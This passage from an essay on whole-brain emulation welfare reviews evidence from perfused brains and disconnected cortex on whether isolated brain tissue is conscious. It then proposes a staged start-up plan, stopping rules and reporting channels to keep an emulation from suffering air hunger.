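*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, a review, says that the lack of overall electrical activity ruled out a recovery of consciousness in the BrainEx pigs. This is reasonable for the brains during the experiment, but it does not show what they could have done without the blocking drugs. Vrselja and colleagues acknowledge that the drugs wash out when they prepare slices, which may be why neurons worked in the slices while the whole brains showed no overall activity. They say further studies are needed to determine whether such a brain could regain it.

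Later work gives some reason to think isolated brains can do more. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes perfusing brains with a fluid based on whole blood, sometimes with a liver in the circuit, and concludes that the liver helps protect the cortex's electrical activity.

Bleeding Edge Biology similarly criticizes Bexorg for avoiding the question of whether its brains could feel anything, since propofol removes the only signal that might indicate experience. It still argues that an undrugged brain would almost certainly not be aware. Tissue that has been short of oxygen tends to fire chaotically, as in a seizure, when circulation returns. An undrugged brain would also lack normal arousal from the brainstem and any input from a body. But nobody has published recordings from an undrugged, perfused human brain over several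 hours, and the argument from damage will weaken if Bexorg learns to keep brains healthy for two weeks.

A silent brain is probably not suffering, so suppression is a good safeguard while it lasts, but it is poor evidence of what will happen when the suppression ends. The reassuring argument also applies poorly to an emulation, which would have an undamaged copy of the brainstem's arousal system if the scan went well.

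### Islands of awareness

Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini used the phrase "islands of awareness" for consciousness in brain tissue that has no sensory input and no way to act. Candidates include perfused brains, brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and the surgically disconnected cortex of some people with epilepsy. The disconnected cortex is the most informative because it belongs to a living person.

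Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before and after this surgery. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected and three had a large part of one. The researchers measured how quickly the signal's power falls as its frequency rises:

power ≈ constant × frequency^exponent

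Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter with an exponent of −2 and to an eighth with −3, so slow waves make up a larger share of the power at −3. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

After surgery, it became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Compared with 44 healthy children, the typical values matched the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, and nine of the ten values lay outside the waking range. The pattern was still present up to three years after surgery. The connected hemisphere still looked awake, although it had also lost its links to the other side. This suggests that the slow waves come from losing input from the thalamus and brainstem.

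Brain scans are harder to interpret. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) found the default-mode network in the eight isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse. This network is a group of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Activity in these regions rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network and other areas was weaker. Colombo and colleagues describe an earlier study of two children, by Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in which a computer classifier matched the isolated hemisphere to patients in a minimally conscious state.

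Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is even a good marker of consciousness. It can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, and break down during vivid psychedelic experiences.

The slow waves are better evidence, but they are not conclusive either. In three sets of studies that woke people from non-REM sleep, people reported no experience after 22 to 50 percent of awakenings and a dream after 12 to 45 percent. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite prominent slow waves. Scalp electrodes may also miss a small area with waking activity. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude only that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none.

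Slow waves in an emulation would be a useful sign that the forebrain was still in a sleep-like state. The makers could record the original person awake and asleep before the scan, then compare the emulation with those recordings instead of with an average across people. They should correct a high drive to breathe even if the emulation's activity looks sleep-like.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Philosophers have proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP) for avoiding suffering in digital minds. Under AMP, developers would create an advanced digital system only if they had a way to know what its experiences were like. They would then monitor its internal states and prevent it from entering any that indicate suffering.

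AMP gets this knowledge from a thought experiment by David Chalmers. Suppose a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, while you look at a red apple. If the final, fully artificial brain saw green, your experience would have to change substantially at some point. If the surgeon then switched you back and forth across that point, your experience would flip between red and green, but you would keep insisting that nothing had changed, because the chips do the same job as the neurons. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that the artificial brain would see red too.

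A digital system passes AMP's test if a series of small steps like these could connect it to a normal human while preserving its functional organisation. Nobody has to carry out the replacement. A faithful brain emulation is the clearest example of a system that could pass.

If the argument works, it supports much of the reasoning in the earlier sections, because an emulation with the same brain activity as a volunteer who is short of air would feel short of air too. But a critic can reply that someone whose functions stayed the same couldn't report a change in experience even if one happened, so the absence of a report proves little. The argument also fails if consciousness depends on being alive, as Seth has suggested.

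AMP would be least helpful during start-up. It defines normal humans as conscious, rational adults who are not affected by drugs, cognitive impairments or psychiatric disorders. An emulation under simulated anaesthesia, or with half its brain switched off, would not resemble them. The makers also could not compare a brain that had no lung, heart or gut signals with a person in that condition, because no such person has ever described it. They could use AMP with more confidence once the emulation was awake and had signals like those of a ventilated volunteer.

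Monitoring is also difficult because nobody has found a reliable marker of air hunger. Several imperfect measurements would be safer than one, particularly if they fail in different ways.

### Starting an emulation in stages

Bexorg has to keep its brains supplied and drugged because the tissue would otherwise die. An emulated forebrain does not deteriorate when it is switched off, so its makers could leave it off at first. Leaving it off is better than simulating propofol, which also weakens the drive to breathe. A brainstem with a dangerously strong drive might look normal under the drug, and the makers would discover the fault only as the drug wore off.

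The following plan is an untested proposal based on the human and animal evidence. All times are as the emulation would experience them.

1. **Test the virtual body alone.** The makers check for the simulator faults described in the previous section before connecting any part of the brain.

2. **Run the brainstem with the forebrain frozen.** They begin with a carbon dioxide value of about 30 mmHg and regular simulated breaths of 1.5 litres. The brainstem may produce no breathing commands at first, because low carbon dioxide can stop the rhythm when nothing is keeping the brain awake. They then raise the value by 1 mmHg at a time towards the person's resting level, wait several minutes after each step, and record the strength of the phrenic commands. This gives a curve that they can compare with the person's own breathing response, ideally measured during sleep.

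3. **Check that the lung signals arrive.** The P-cells in the nucleus of the solitary tract should follow the simulated lung volume. The makers then stop the breaths for about ten seconds and look for neurons above the breathing centres that start firing, as the midbrain neuron did in cats when researchers paused the ventilator. These neurons should fall silent when the breaths return.

4. **Run the forebrain in a sleep-like state.** The makers hold the brainstem's arousal signals low and check for slow waves like those in the person's own sleep recordings. They also check that connecting the forebrain has not increased the drive to breathe.

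5. **Let it wake for a few seconds at a time.** They run it for 5 seconds, pause it and inspect the recordings, then continue to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds in total.

The third step answers the criticism of flat recordings. A flat recording is reassuring only if the makers have already seen the monitor respond to the problem it is supposed to detect. But the test deliberately provokes the air hunger pathway, and nobody can rule out that a brainstem feels something without a forebrain. The makers should therefore keep the test short and repeat it no more than they need to.

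In the fifth step, it is better to continue a single run than to restart from the same saved state each time. The emulation would not notice the pauses and would live through 160 seconds in all. Restarting for each of the six runs would bring the total to 315 seconds, and if the opening moments were distressing, the makers would cause that distress six times.

Short runs limit the harm if the emulation starts with no air hunger. By the earlier estimate, air hunger would then still be mild five seconds after the lungs stopped. But a sudden panic response, or a drive to breathe that was already high when the forebrain woke, might be severe immediately.

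### When to stop

The makers should write the stopping rules before the first run, as the BrainEx team did, and let software pause the emulation without a person's approval. Someone outside the team should also be able to stop it. People who have worked for years towards a first waking emulation may be tempted to explain away a bad reading.

The limits below are starting points. They are deliberately strict because a false alarm does little harm. A paused emulation can continue from exactly where it stopped, although giving an anaesthetic to a living brain changes it.

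| What the makers observe | Reason to stop | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide above the person's resting level | The margin before air hunger may be only a few mmHg | Find out why the ceiling failed |
| A simulated breath more than five seconds late | Air hunger could become severe within a minute | Repair the lung program before resuming |
| Phrenic commands as strong as those recorded at 2 mmHg above the resting level | The drive is too high, even if the carbon dioxide value looks normal | Return to the frozen forebrain and look for the source |
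| Activity in the neurons that responded to missing breaths | Drive may be unmatched despite apparently normal lung signals | Check the vagal signals and the P-cells |
| Strong activity in the periaqueductal grey | Possible panic | Check acidity, heart signals and astrocyte activity |
| Seizure-like activity | The forebrain model may be faulty, and reports would be unreliable | Return to the sleep-like state |
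| A recording or monitoring program fails | Nobody would know whether the other limits still held | Restore the monitor before resuming |
| The emulation reports distress or uses its stop control | Its own account is the best available evidence | Pause it, correct the cause, and ask again |

The rule for phrenic commands uses the curve from the second step. In the earlier example, a rise of 2 mmHg could add about 22 points of air hunger. Waking up also increases the drive to breathe, so this rule would probably cause some false alarms. The makers could relax the rule after the emulation had said several times that it was comfortable at that level.

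The table omits insula activity because ordinary breathing also causes it, so using it as a trigger to stop would end almost every run. It would still be worth recording, because the makers could later compare it with what the emulation said.

Some unpleasant sensations need not end the project. AMP is concerned with suffering that is bad on the whole, and most people have held their breath until it became uncomfortable without being harmed. A few seconds of mild air hunger might be acceptable if the person had agreed to it before the scan and it prevented much worse distress later. An hour of it while the makers looked for a fault would not be acceptable, because they could search the saved record instead.

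If the makers cannot find the cause, they should leave the emulation paused. Deleting it would end any chance of correcting the problem, and running it again unchanged would probably produce the same result.

### Allowing it to report

The emulation should have a way to answer from the moment it wakes, although it may need 20 or 40 seconds to understand where it is and respond. A simulated voice might fail because of a fault in the speech muscles, so the emulation should have at least two simple signals, such as moving its eyes and pressing a button. If the virtual body does not move, the makers can read the motor commands for these signals.

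The first question should be whether the brain wants more air. Questions about fear, pain, hunger and thirst can follow, and each needs a separate answer. The makers should also check that the answers are reliable. They could ask the brain to signal yes and no on request, then secretly make the simulated breaths larger or leave them unchanged, and see whether its ratings of air hunger follow the changes. Making the breaths smaller would test the same thing but could cause distress.

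The emulation's report will sometimes conflict with the recordings. If it says it is short of air while every measurement looks normal, the makers should believe it, because the measurements have not been validated in any brain like this one. If it says it is comfortable while its drive is high, its report is harder to interpret. It might be like the patient with an insular tumour who noticed a breathing problem without being bothered by it, or it might be unable to recognise or describe its distress. Lowering the drive would be sensible in both cases and would have little downside.

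Silence is the most dangerous result, because an emulation may be in distress and unable to report it. The man with Guillain-Barré syndrome was conscious and short of breath for much of a month in which he could not tell anyone. If an emulation appears to be awake but has not answered after 160 seconds, its makers should pause it and find out why before resuming it.
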